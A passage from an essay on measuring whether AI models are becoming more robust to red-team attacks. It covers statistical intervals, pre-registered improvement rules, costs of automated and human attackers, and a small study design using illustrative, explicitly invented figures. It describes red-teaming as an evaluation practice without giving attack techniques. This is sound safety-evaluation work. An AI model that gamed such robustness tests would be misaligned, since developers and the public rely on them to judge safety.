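The 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 13 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation assumes that the 300 goals are independent. If they came from only 40 scenarios, the testers would have to treat each scenario as a unit, and the interval would probably be wider.

Before running anything, the testers would publish a rule for what counts as an improvement. For a new model and its predecessor, the rule might require that:

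- the whole interval for the difference favours the new model, on both the refreshed suite and the adaptive attacks;
- no kind of harm gets worse by more than 2 points;
- refusals of harmless requests rise by no more than 1 point.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but they can change the conclusion. Under this rule, the 1.1-point increase in Opus 5's overall failures on plain harmful requests wouldn't by itself count against it, although a larger increase in one category could. Under a stricter rule that allowed no increase, Opus 5 wouldn't count as safer. Testers who chose the rule after seeing the results could reach whichever conclusion they preferred.

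For a group of models, the rule should also specify whether the average, the weakest model or most of the models have to improve. Testers who make 20 separate comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false positive, so they need to name the main comparison in advance.

### Is this too expensive?

The main objection to such a study is that few people could carry it out. Judging by FAR.AI's figures, it spent between $3,700 and $5,000 per model on 1,000 random attacks. A panel of ten models would therefore cost up to $50,000 per round, which a government institute or a large company can easily afford. Human attackers are a bigger problem because experts are scarce. Giving each of the ten models the 100 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Opus 5 would take 1,000 hours of expert time, and the testers would have to repeat much of this work each year.

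Access to older models may be harder to get than funding. Outsiders can't test a closed model after its developer retires it, and developers may not want competitors to see a direct comparison. Developers could agree to keep old models available to one independent tester, such as AISI, and let it publish the results without revealing the attacks. Until they do, outsiders can repeatedly test a fixed set of open-weight models, but the results won't show whether the best closed models are improving.

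A much smaller study can support the claim that a new model is more robust than its predecessor. An automated attacker that the developer hasn't used in training makes ten attempts at each of 300 goals on each model, with the same safeguards. It makes all ten attempts even if an early one succeeds, so that a better judge can rescore the responses later. The 6,000 attempts would cost $300 at 5 cents each. Two people could each label 200 responses from both models in a few days. The testers would also add a few hundred harmless requests to check for unnecessary refusals.

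Using the invented results above, the developer could write: "With ten attempts per goal and no extra safeguards, an automated attacker achieved 12% of 300 harmful goals on our new model and 20% on its predecessor, a difference of 8 points (95% interval: 3 to 13)." Readers would then know which attacker and conditions the claim covers, which they couldn't learn from "our safest model yet".
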